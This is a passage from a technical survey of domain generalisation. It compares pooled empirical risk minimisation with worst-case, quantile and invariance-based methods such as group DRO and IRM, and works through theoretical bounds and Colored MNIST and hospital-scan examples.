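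Suppose some hospitals record every borderline scan as a tumour and the rest record none. If 60 per cent of hospitals record tumours, "tumour" is the best single answer. Among three training hospitals, the majority follows the less common convention 35 per cent of the time. A learner that copies this majority has an error rate 20 percentage points higher than necessary, so its average excess risk on borderline scans is 7.0 points. A million more scans from the same three hospitals would not reduce this excess, but data from 101 hospitals would cut it to about 0.4 points.

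For the least favourable split of conventions, no algorithm can guarantee an excess risk below 8.7 points with three training domains, or 7.1 points with five. When the number of training domains $n$ is large, this limit is about $0.17/\sqrt n$, so it falls to one point at about 290 domains and half a point at about 1,160.

The general theorem also depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the model class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With $d$ inputs in the hard problem and $n\ge d$ training domains, the minimax excess risk is at least

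$$c\,\min\left\{\frac{d-1}{nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}\right\},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant and $h$, between 0 and 1, is the minimum bias of the coins. When the coins are nearly fair, an excess risk of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ domains. When they are strongly biased, $d/(h\epsilon)$ may be enough.

The factor $d-1$ is hard to reconcile with the construction. If every domain contains all the inputs in the same proportions, a learner can average each input's labels over the training domains and predict the more common one. By Hoeffding's inequality, its expected excess risk is then at most about $0.61/\sqrt n$, however many inputs there are. A larger bound requires domains that each contain information about only a few inputs, like the single-picture domains of Gouk and colleagues. The need for about $1/\epsilon^2$ domains is therefore better supported than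 the dependence on $d$.

The condition $n\ge d$ also excludes most benchmarks, since a large network can label far more than five inputs in every possible way. If the theorem is correct, the bound at $n=d$ still applies to a learner with fewer domains, because having fewer domains can't improve the guarantee. For nearly fair coins that bound is close to $c$, but we can't turn it into an error rate for PACS without a value for $c$.

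### More domains help every method

Wang, Wu and Zhang also trained nine DomainBed algorithms on versions of Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST with up to 192 training domains. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time. The colour's reliability as a predictor varies between domains. In their test domain the colour is uninformative, so no model's expected accuracy can exceed 75 per cent. The table gives accuracy with training-domain validation.

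| Training domains | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 65.9% | 55.0% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 69.7% |
| 24 | 73.3% | 73.6% | 73.5% | 69.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

Having too few domains explains much of the low accuracy, but not why the methods perform about equally well. Group DRO and CORAL still match ERM at 192 domains, where all three are close to the maximum accuracy. IRM narrows its gap with ERM but never outperforms it.

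This experiment's design suits pooling. Wang, Wu and Zhang drew the relation between colour and label at random over its whole range, so colour is misleading in about half of the domains. Over many domains these relations cancel out, and the network learns from the pooled data to ignore colour, which is ideal for this test domain. But the variety of domains matters as well as their number. In the original Colored MNIST, colour is a good guide to the label in two domains and a bad one in the third. A network trained on 192 domains that all resembled the first two would still fail on the third.

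Unlimited data per domain is only a theoretical convenience. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) concludes that the number of examples needed from each domain falls as domains are added, down to a fixed minimum. But the proof relies on a pooled model fitting the training domains at least as well as separate models fitted to each, when in fact the separate models fit at least as well as the pooled one. If two domains give opposite labels to the same inputs, separate models can fit both without error, while the pooled model is wrong half the time however many examples it has.

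### When a low average is not enough

So far, success has meant a low average loss over domains. Suppose a health service tests two models at 20 hospitals of equal size. Model A makes no errors at 19 of them but misreads 40 per cent of scans at the last, so its average error is 2 per cent. Model B misreads 3 per cent at every hospital. Selecting on pooled error favours A, and more scans from the same hospitals won't change that, because A has the lower average. But if the health service allows at most 10 per cent error at any hospital, it must choose B.

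Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study this second kind of goal. They want a model whose error stays below a threshold $\tau$ on almost every domain, including unseen ones. They assume that training and test domains are random draws from the same source, and that some model in the class has an error comfortably below $\tau$ on all of them. They do not restrict how the domains differ. Their learner, min-max ERM, picks the model whose worst training domain is least bad:

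$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\ \max_{j\le n}\ \hat L_j(f),$$

where $\hat L_j(f)$ is the average loss on the training data from domain $j$. In the hospital example it compares 40 per cent with 3 and picks B.

We can estimate how far to trust a model that passes on every training domain by treating each domain as a test that the model either passes or fails. A model that fails on more than a fraction $\gamma$ of all domains passes $n$ random ones with probability less than $(1-\gamma)^n$. If the learner chooses among $N$ models, the probability that at least one such model passes all $n$ is less than $N(1-\gamma)^n$. The table shows the largest share of unseen domains on which a model that passed every test might still fail, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming error rates are known exactly.

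| Training domains | One model, fixed in advance | Chosen from 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 96% |
| 5 | 45% | 86% |
| 20 | 14% | 39% |
| 100 | 3% | 9% |

With three to five domains, the guarantee is almost worthless even for a modest choice of models.

### The domain shattering dimension

A class of neural networks contains infinitely many models, so the calculation needs a replacement for $N$. Dwork, Hu and Shao use what they call the domain shattering dimension. Given the threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\eta$, the class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing them into two groups, it contains a model with error below $\tau-\eta$ on every domain in the first group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. The dimension $D$ is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

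Take a threshold of 10 per cent, a margin of 5 points, and four models with these error rates at two hospitals:

| Model | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | 15% | 15% |

Every pattern of passing and failing occurs, so the class shatters both hospitals and $D$ is 2. Knowing that a model passes at one hospital doesn't help us predict whether it passes at the other. If we remove models 2 and 3, each remaining model either passes at both hospitals or fails at both, so $D$ falls to 1 and one hospital is enough to tell the good model from the bad one. A complicated class can therefore have a small $D$ if its models differ only in ways that don't affect whether they pass in each domain.

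With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of domains on which the min-max model exceeds the threshold is at most of order

$$\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound shrinks roughly as $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ term in the average-loss bounds, because some model is known to pass everywhere. But it limits the share of failing domains, whereas the average-loss bounds limit excess risk.

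Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a failing share below order $(D+\log(1/\delta))/n$, up to a constant cap. This doesn't exactly match the upper bound, because the lower bound uses a slightly stricter threshold and its proof adds new domains to the family, some of which include the original domains with their labels reversed. The claim would be false without some such addition. For example, if no two domains shared any inputs, a learner who knew the family in advance might know the right answer for each domain without any training data.

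The new dimension $D$ is never much larger than the VC dimension $d$. For any family of domains, it is at most of order $d\log(1/\eta)$. So any class that can learn from a finite number of examples in one domain can also meet this goal with a finite number of domains, if it contains a model that passes everywhere. Some classes reach this order, such as the class of rules that answer "yes" above a cut-off and "no" below it, for which $d$ is 1. Dwork, Hu and Shao choose the inputs and labels so that the error rate moves back and forth across the threshold as the cut-off rises, in a different pattern for each domain. Their construction shatters four domains with a margin of 1 point and seven with a margin of 0.1 points.

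### Domains chosen by an opponent

Hospitals with research data are not a random sample of all hospitals. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) considers models trained at well-funded medical centres and used in rural clinics, and lets an opponent choose both the training domains and the test domain. No learner can guarantee a low error under these conditions, because the training hospitals could all be identical, and their data might then contain no information about a very different clinic.

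The paper therefore defines a benchmark set of every model whose error is at most a threshold $b$ on each of the $k$ training domains. The learner must do nearly as well on any new domain as the worst model in this set. This guarantee is weak if the models in the set make different predictions on the new domain, but the training data give no reason to prefer one of them to another.

Suppose some model has an error of at most $a$ on every training domain, with $a$ below the pass mark. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is

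$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\,k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

The factor $k$ comes from a hard problem in which each training domain reveals the flaw in a different group of bad models. A bad model has an error just above $b$ on one training domain and $a$ on the others, while a single good model has an error of $a$ on all of them. On the new domain, the good model is always right and each bad one is wrong half the time. The learner has to examine every training domain closely, because each bad model does worse than the good one on only one of them. With 20 domains, $a$ at 5 per cent and $b$ at 10, the good model's average error is only about a quarter of a percentage point lower than a bad model's, so the difference is hard to see in pooled data.

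The cost falls sharply if a model may fail on a small fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains and stay in the benchmark set. The factor $k$ becomes $1/\gamma$, provided that $\gamma$ is at least $1/k$ and at most 1/4, so for a fixed $\gamma$ the total is of order $d$ however many domains there are. With $d=100$ and the same $a$ and $b$, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the confidence term, the two formulas give:

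| Training domains | No failures allowed | Failures allowed on 10% of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80,000 examples | 40,000 examples |
| 1,000 | 4,000,000 examples | 40,000 examples |

The learner now has to reject only models that fail on more than 10 per cent of the domains. For any such model, a random sample of 29 domains has at least a 95 per cent chance of including one on which it fails, whether there are 100 domains or 10,000. The drawback is that allowing failures on 5 per cent of domains would let model A back into the benchmark set.

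Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu screen the models domain by domain. One of their two procedures works as follows:

1. Choose a training domain at random and draw a small batch of labelled examples from it.
2. Give each model a failure mark if its error on the batch is above the midpoint between $a$ and $b$.
3. Repeat with new batches, and return the model with the fewest marks.

Model A would get a mark in about one batch in 20, and model B hardly ever, so B would win after enough batches. Pooling adds up the errors themselves, so A's perfect scores at 19 hospitals can make up for its result at the last one. The other procedure tests average error on small groups of domains, and each group is a single domain when no failures are allowed.

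A few labelled examples from the new domain would not reduce the worst-case need for training data. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that this need persists until the learner has roughly enough examples from the new domain to learn from those alone.

They also apply the relaxed benchmark to randomly drawn domains. For a fixed $\gamma$, the learner again needs a total of order $d$ labelled examples, compared with roughly $kd$ for the 2025 paper's version of min-max ERM. The learner still needs as many domains as the domain shattering dimension requires, and the guaranteed limit on the share of failing domains rises by $\gamma$.

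### Group DRO with few domains

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2020, is the practical counterpart of min-max ERM. In the 20-hospital example, B becomes the better choice after a small shift of weight towards the bad hospital, from 5 per cent under pooling to more than 7.5 per cent.

With few training domains, pooling and group DRO may never disagree. Suppose that model A misreads 40 per cent of scans at 5 per cent of all hospitals. Three random training hospitals have an 86 per cent chance of including none of these bad hospitals, in which case A looks perfect and both methods choose it. If one of the three is bad, A's average error is 13 per cent, and both methods choose B. The methods also agree for any other number of training hospitals up to 13, because even one bad hospital raises A's average error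 above B's 3 per cent. With 14 hospitals, one of them bad, A's average is 2.9 per cent, so pooling picks A while group DRO picks B. It takes 59 training hospitals to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad one.

Large networks are another reason for ties. If a network can fit all its training domains almost perfectly, none of them has a high loss, so reweighting changes little, even though the network may still fail on a new domain.

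The evidence that group DRO improves results on the worst unseen domains is weak. Its large win in WILDS was on online comments, where the test groups also appeared in training. ERM beat it on the three other WILDS datasets that are evaluated on low-end performance. The Colored MNIST results with up to 192 domains come from a single test domain, so they can't show whether group DRO helps on the worst domains.

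### Between the average and the worst case

Minimising the worst loss can also be too cautious. If one training hospital has badly mislabelled scans, every model will do poorly there, and group DRO may sacrifice accuracy everywhere else for a small gain at that hospital. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a compromise. For a chosen level $\alpha$, they minimise the smallest error $t$ that satisfies

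$$\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[L_P(f)\le t\big]\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

At a level of 90 per cent, the method tries to minimise the error that a model stays at or below on 90 per cent of domains. A level of 100 per cent corresponds to the worst-case error and 50 per cent to the median error, which may differ from the average.

The error distribution over all domains is unknown, so Eastwood and colleagues estimate it from the training domains. Their algorithm replaces each training domain's error with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. The estimate allows for the possibility that an unseen domain has a higher error than any training domain. The table compares the two hospital models under each rule, using a standard formula for the width of the curves.

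| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (pooling) | 2% | 3% | A |
| Worst domain (group DRO) | 40% | 3% | B |
| 95% quantile, no smoothing | 0% | 3% | A |
| 96% quantile, no smoothing | 40% | 3% | B |
| 90% quantile, with smoothing | 8.4% | 3% | B |

Without smoothing, the choice changes abruptly just above the 95 per cent level. With smoothing, the one bad hospital widens all of A's curves, and the method picks B at any level above about 68 per cent. The width formula therefore matters as much as the level, and it is in effect an assumption about how bad unseen domains can be.

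Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of domains and examples grow, without assuming covariate shift. More examples make the error limit more accurate, but only more domains can give a precise figure for the share of domains on which it holds. They acknowledge that a tight guarantee requires many domains. With three domains, any estimate of the 90 per cent quantile depends largely on the smoothing.

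They evaluate quantiles of performance as well as averages, and report that their algorithm outperforms leading methods on Colored MNIST and on datasets from WILDS and DomainBed. Quantiles are more relevant than averages to poorly served domains. But the inventors ran this comparison themselves, and many gains of that kind shrank in DomainBed.

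## When can a method that looks for stable relationships beat pooling?

Two or three training domains are too few to estimate an average or a quantile over all domains precisely. A learner may still do well on a new domain if some relationship between input and label holds in every domain and comparing the training domains reveals it. Invariance methods rely on this. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) made the case for them by introducing Colored MNIST, a dataset on which pooling fails badly.

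### Colored MNIST

The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Arjovsky and colleagues label each digit correctly and then flip the label with 25 per cent probability, so the digit's shape predicts the final label 75 per cent of the time in every domain. They then colour each image red or green so that the colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one training domain, 80 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test domain.

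In the pooled training data, colour therefore predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time and shape 75 per cent. A model that follows colour whenever the two conflict has a lower training error than one that follows shape, but it is right only 10 per cent of the time in the test domain. The table compares these theoretical figures with the accuracy of the networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained.

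| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule, in theory | 85% | 10% |
| Shape rule, in theory | 75% | 75% |
| Pooling | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooling on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Pooling's training accuracy is above 85 per cent, the highest expected accuracy for any rule based on shape and colour, so the network probably memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM comes within about 6 points of the greyscale model, even though nobody specified that colour was the problem.

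### Why the theorems don't protect pooling here

Colored MNIST does not satisfy covariate shift. When an image's shape suggests one label and its colour suggests the other, the label suggested by the shape is correct with probability 25 per cent in the first training domain, 43 per cent in the second and 96 per cent in the test domain. The best prediction for the same image is therefore the colour's label in the training domains and the shape's label in the test domain, which is posterior drift.

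The upper bounds on pooling's transfer risk allow posterior drift, but they require the training and test domains to be random draws from one source. If all three domains here were equally likely, colour would be right 60 per cent of the time on average, and pooling would learn to use shape after enough draws. But the training data never include the reversed domain. In Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski's online game, the reversed domain would be an extreme extrapolation from the training domains, with a weight of −7 on the first and 8 on the second.

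The lower bounds, which limit every algorithm, don't apply either. They rely on hard problems in which some domains' labels give no information about the labels in other domains. Here the shape of a digit has the same relationship to its label in every domain, and an algorithm that exploits this can beat a worst-case limit that covers a much larger set of problems.

### The objective and its practical substitute

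IRM divides a model into a feature map $\Phi$ and a final classifier $w$, and requires the same $w$ to be optimal in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}L_{P_j}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}L_{P_j}(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } j.$$

The constraint excludes colour. With labels $+1$ and $-1$ and squared error, the best prediction from colour alone is $\pm0.8$ in the first training domain and $\pm0.6$ in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both. The best prediction from shape alone is $\pm0.5$ in both, so shape satisfies the constraint. A feature map that gives every image the same value also satisfies it, but has a higher loss.

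Solving this problem exactly is hard, because every candidate $\Phi$ requires a separate optimisation in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the final classifier at the number 1 and penalise a model if rescaling its output would lower the loss in an individual domain. They call the result IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\{L_{P_j}(\Phi)+\lambda\left|\frac{d}{dw}L_{P_j}(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right|^2\right\}.$$

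Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives pooling, and a small $\lambda$ gives nearly the same result. With half the squared error as the loss, the best colour rule for the pooled data outputs $\pm0.7$. The derivative is then $-0.07$ in one domain and $+0.07$ in the other, so the penalty is only 0.0049 per domain. The colour rule's average loss is 0.255, against 0.375 for the shape rule, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 24.5 for the shape rule to have the lower total.

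### More domains than spurious features

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training domains. That ratio turns out to matter, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed with a simple model. A label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ determines the averages of two groups of features:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I).$$

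The stable features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every domain, while the mean and variance of the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ vary. The learner observes a mixture $x=f(z_c,z_e)$ and has unlimited data from each training domain.

If $f$ is linear, IRM's best solution uses only the stable features when the number of training domains $n$ exceeds $d_e$, except in degenerate cases. If $n\le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some model that relies on spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training risk than the best stable model, so it scores better on IRM's objective.

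The failure occurs because a combination of spurious features can keep the same relationship to the label across the training domains even when each feature's own relationship changes. Suppose that grass and a fence both help to identify horses. In the first domain their average scores are 1.5 and 0.5 for a horse, and $-1.5$ and $-0.5$ otherwise. In the second domain the two features swap averages. Their sum averages $\pm2$ in both domains, and if each feature has independent noise with a variance of 1, a classifier that uses only the sum is right 92 per cent of the time in both. The sum therefore meets IRM's criterion, but in a new domain where both features' averages change sign, the same classifier is right 8 per cent of the time. A third training domain in which both features average $\pm1.5$ would show that the relationship is not stable, because the sum would average $\pm3$ there.

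Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that IRM removes spurious features in a linear setting if it has enough domains. With five stable and five spurious features, their theorem requires seven domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that six are enough and also that six are necessary, and the second result is new and more damaging to IRM. With five hospitals, IRM could remove at most four spurious features, and medical images may well have hundreds.

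When $f$ is nonlinear, even $n>d_e$ may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only stable features near the training data and switches to pooling's solution everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious features, they can make the switch affect fewer than one training example in a trillion, so the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. But in a test domain far from the training domains, the model behaves like the pooled model on nearly every input. If the spurious relations also reverse strongly enough there, its error rate exceeds roughly 97 per cent.

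This proves that a model can score nearly perfectly on the training objective without being stable, but not that training a network would produce such a model. The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST did mostly learn shape.

### A flaw in the penalty

Even with one spurious feature and plenty of domains, the wrong model can satisfy the practical penalty. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample that reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape matches the label 90 per cent of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the training domains and 10 per cent in the test domain. They compute the best predictors exactly, so neither sampling noise nor poor optimisation affects the losses below.

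| Method | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the rescaling condition only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 approaches the last row as $\lambda$ grows, so a heavier penalty makes the model depend more on colour.

The rescaling condition gives only one equation per domain, $\mathbb E[\Phi^2]=\mathbb E[\Phi Y]$. The bad model outputs 0.96 in favour of a label when shape and colour agree on it, and 0.29 in favour of the shape's label when they conflict. These outputs satisfy the equation however reliable colour is, so adding domains of the same kind can't rule the model out. The full constraint excludes it because the average label after an output of 0.96 differs between the training domains, at 0.95 in the first and 0.93 in the second. In the test domain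 that average is zero, so the model's confident predictions are right only half the time.

All three models still follow shape when the two features conflict, so each has a 10 per cent error rate in every domain. Only the model's confidence estimates get worse, which matters for a diagnosis but wouldn't show up in DomainBed's accuracy scores. But when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on an image version of this problem, IRMv1 did about as well as pooling.

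They also show that IRM is fragile when data are limited. With three training domains in which shape gives the right label 75 per cent of the time, the rescaling condition gives a good stable model. When they changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error, the only remaining solution was to output zero for every image. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

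### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Validation on the training domains can't help choose $\lambda$ in Colored MNIST, since the colour rule scores 85 per cent there and the shape rule 75. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at the test domain. Kamath and colleagues report that this 2019 experiment chose IRM's hyperparameters to maximise the lowest accuracy across the training and test domains, but set pooling's arbitrarily. When they instead compared the two methods over random hyperparameters, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than pooling on the original dataset, but selecting a model on the training domains would have picked one that did worse than always outputting zero.

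A later method changes the validation data as well as the training data. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) first train a network to predict which domain an image comes from, given its label. On Colored MNIST, the features it learns should mainly encode colour. They then pair each image with one that has similar features but the opposite label, so that colour no longer predicts the label in either the training or the validation set.

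The method's reported accuracy averages 71.2 per cent over the three possible test domains, and is 69.7 per cent when the reversed domain is the unseen one, without using test data for selection. The average is far above the 52.0 per cent that pooling averages in DomainBed. But the method assumes that whatever distinguishes the domains is spurious. If hospitals differ in how severe their patients' disease is, it might remove useful medical information.

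Knowing the spurious feature in advance makes the problem much easier. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on its own version of coloured digits. IRM did no better than pooling with either of two ways of dividing the data into domains, while a model trained on greyscale images, which removed the spurious colour, worked perfectly.

### How the spurious relation arises

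Pooling and IRM aim at the same model under covariate shift, so IRM should have nothing to gain there. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, confirm this for a finite class of $N$ models that contains the true relation. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, pooling needs about

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

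examples, where $L$ is the largest possible loss. For a large class, IRM's formula differs only in having $4N$ in place of $2N$. With a million models and 95 per cent confidence, that is 4 per cent more data.

IRM gains an advantage when some inputs are anti-causal, meaning that the label causes them, or confounded, meaning that a hidden factor influences both the input and the label. Colour in Colored MNIST is anti-causal because the label determines it. A scanner's mark on an X-ray might be confounded if sicker patients are more likely both to have the disease and to be scanned at the bedside.

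For these cases Ahuja and colleagues use a linear model, originally from Arjovsky and colleagues:

$$Y=\gamma^{\top}Z_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X=S(Z_1,Z_2).$$

The coefficients $\gamma$ are the same in every domain, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the stable features $Z_1$. The spurious features $Z_2$ may be correlated with the noise, and the learner sees only the mixture $X$. Pooling uses $Z_2$ to predict part of the noise, so it converges to the wrong coefficients even with unlimited data. A version of IRM that allows a penalty of up to order $\epsilon$ comes within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the right coefficients. The number of examples it uses grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data.

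Unlike the bounds in favour of pooling, this result separates the two methods by more than a constant factor, because pooling's error never falls to zero. But it requires strong assumptions. The model class must contain the right coefficients and exclude those close to zero, because a model that always outputs zero has no penalty. The domains must also differ in enough directions. If the true relation is a polynomial of degree $p$ in $d$ inputs, the number of domains must grow as $d^p$, which for a quadratic in 100 inputs is on the order of 10,000. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the proof of the linear result. Ahuja and colleagues say they have corrected it and that the main findings are unchanged.

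Their experiments fit the theory. They tested both methods on the original Colored MNIST, which is anti-causal, and on three new variants. IRM and pooling performed similarly on the variant with covariate shift, and IRM did better on the original and on the confounded and mixed variants. But in the confounded case, IRM's error rate was 45 per cent, against 70 per cent for pooling, so even IRM was only slightly better than guessing.

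### Fewer domains by matching features

A different kind of invariance can reduce the number of domains dramatically. IRM looks for features that give the same label probabilities in every domain. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, instead look for features that have the same distribution in every domain once the label is known. They keep the linear Gaussian model of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* but add random variation to how the spurious features vary together in each domain. Their algorithm has four steps:

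1. Divide the training domains into separate groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of feature combinations whose variances and covariances, given the label, match across the domains. Discard the rest.
3. Repeat with the next group, starting from the combinations that remain, until their number equals the number of stable features.
4. Train an ordinary pooled classifier on those.

A spurious combination may match by chance in one group but is unlikely to match again in a new one. Each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions, so the number of domains needed grows only as the logarithm of $d_e$, ignoring smaller factors. If every round halved the dimensions, removing 1,000 spurious features would take about 10 rounds, whereas IRM would need more than 1,000 domains.

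Chen and colleagues also prove that pooling can fail with up to $d_e$ domains in this model. Suppose a linear classifier is so accurate in training that its score for the correct label is, on average, more than twice what the stable features could contribute. The spurious features must then supply over half of the score. If their means reverse in the test domain, the average score becomes negative and the classifier is wrong more than half the time. The theorem covers any classifier this accurate in training. Applying it to pooling requires the extra assumption that pooling produces such a classifier, which is plausible when spurious features are numerous and strong.

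The logarithmic result assumes that the algorithm has unlimited examples from each domain and knows the number of stable features in advance. The theorem covers the number of domains needed, but not the computation needed to find the best combinations. Chen and colleagues add that another algorithm solves their model with a constant number of domains, but is too brittle to use elsewhere. The model's random covariances evidently make the problem much easier, and spurious features in real data may not vary in such a helpful way.

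The theorem gives some support to CORAL, which takes a similar approach. It doesn't cover CORAL itself, because CORAL trains the features and classifier together and uses all the domains at once.

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) studies linear regression with finite data. Like IRMv1, it adds a penalty for departures from invariance, weighted by $\gamma$, to the pooled loss. The proof compares this objective at any candidate coefficients with its value at the true ones. The curvature of the squared error favours the true coefficients, but sampling noise in the penalty can cancel this advantage. The noise term is proportional to $\gamma$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so doubling $\gamma$ requires about four times as much data to keep the noise at the same level. A heavy penalty may be needed to remove a spurious variable, but one that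 is too heavy for a small dataset can make the estimate worse.

### Can pooling find the stable relationship by itself?

Pooling sometimes learns the stable relationship without any penalty. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that it does so when the training domains differ strongly from one another. In their main example, the label is $\gamma z_1$ plus noise of variance $b$, and a spurious feature $z_2$ is the label plus noise of variance $c$. Linear regression on both features gives weights of

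$$\gamma\,\frac{c}{b+c}\ \text{ on } z_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{b}{b+c}\ \text{ on } z_2.$$

If $b$ is 1 and $c$ rises from 1 to 30 across thirty domains, pooling gives $z_2$ a weight of only about 0.06. Thirty identical domains with $c$ fixed at the average of 15.5 would give exactly the same weight, so the weight is small because $z_2$ is noisy, not because the domains differ.

The same objection applies to their experiment on Colored MNIST. Models did better when colour was right 90 per cent of the time in one training domain and 50 per cent in the other than when the figures were 90 and 80 per cent. In the first case colour is right 70 per cent of the time on average, less often than shape, so pooling should prefer shape. Two identical domains in which colour is right 70 per cent of the time would have the same effect.

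Zheng and Teng also state a general theorem in which a larger upper limit $\alpha$ on the divergence between domains gives a smaller bound on error. This can't support their conclusion, because nearly identical domains also satisfy a large upper limit, so the smaller bound would apply to them too. The theorem is also false as printed. It bounds the share of the domains' labelling functions that lie at a distance of at least $\varepsilon$ from the learned model, and it allows $\varepsilon$ to be zero. The share is then always 100 per cent, but the printed bound is about 4 per cent with 1,000 domains, the largest permitted $\alpha$ and 95 per cent confidence.

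They propose that pooling finds the invariant model if the causal relation is linear and unaffected by other variables, which is more plausible. But this can hold only if no input is an effect of the label, because pooling gives such an input a positive weight in their own example. The remaining case is close to covariate shift with a correct model, where Ahuja and colleagues had already found that the two methods agree.

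### A few examples from the test domain

The training domains may narrow the choice to a few relationships without showing which one will last. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) assumes that the training and test domains share an unknown projection of the features, an assumption inspired by IRM. It proves that a learner can use this link to achieve high accuracy with far fewer examples from the test domain. It also introduces a complexity measure, the distance dimension, and derives bounds for linear maps and neural networks.

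Colored MNIST shows why this could work. A learner that had narrowed its choice to the shape rule and the colour rule could test both on five labelled images from the reversed domain, and the shape rule would score higher about 98 per cent of the time. This is a gain over learning from the test domain alone, and the abstract does not compare the approach with pooling. The approach is also not domain generalisation in the strict sense, because it uses labelled examples from the test domain.

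### What has to be known beforehand

An invariance method loses accuracy wherever the spurious relation still holds. On Colored MNIST, the shape rule is 10 points worse than the colour rule in domains like the training ones and 65 points better in the reversed domain. If future domains are a mix of both kinds, the shape rule is more accurate on average only when more than about 13 per cent of them are reversed.

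If the training domains were a large random sample of the future ones, pooling would switch to shape at the same point, because colour would then be right less than 75 per cent of the time in the pooled data. An invariance method can therefore gain average accuracy only if the sample is too small to represent the reversed domains or the future differs systematically from the past. If the goal is accuracy on the worst domain, the shape rule is better whenever a reversed domain can occur.

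The user must also know which relationship is stable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching feature distributions for each label could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, but would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains. The user can tell from the training data that colour's reliability fell from 90 to 80 per cent between training domains, but not whether it will be 70 or 10 per cent in the next domain, or whether shape's reliability will stay at 75 per cent.

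In his thesis, Arjovsky looks for assumptions that are approximately true in real problems and still strong enough to improve generalisation. The assumptions of the theorems above meet the second condition more clearly than the first, especially for images, where nobody knows how many spurious features there are.

How the labels were produced is often easier to establish. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label pictures by looking at them, the probability of each label given the picture is often stable, so pooling is likely to work. But when an X-ray is labelled with a biopsy result, the disease affects both the image and the biopsy, and the relation between them may change from one hospital to another. A hospital group with biopsy labels, many sites and a known reason to expect the relation to change has a much stronger case for using an invariance method than someone classifying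 drawings of animals labelled by eye.

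## When does information about the test domain help?

Invariance methods look for a relationship that holds in every domain. When the right answer depends on the domain, it may be better to give the model domain metadata, meaning information about the domain that is available at prediction time. For example, a hospital could supply a description of its scanners or a few hundred unlabelled scans.

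The theorems in favour of ERM don't rule out a gain from metadata, because they compare algorithms with the best single function of the input. If hospitals label borderline scans differently, a model that also receives each hospital's convention could label every scan correctly, which no function of the scan alone can do.

### The original formulation

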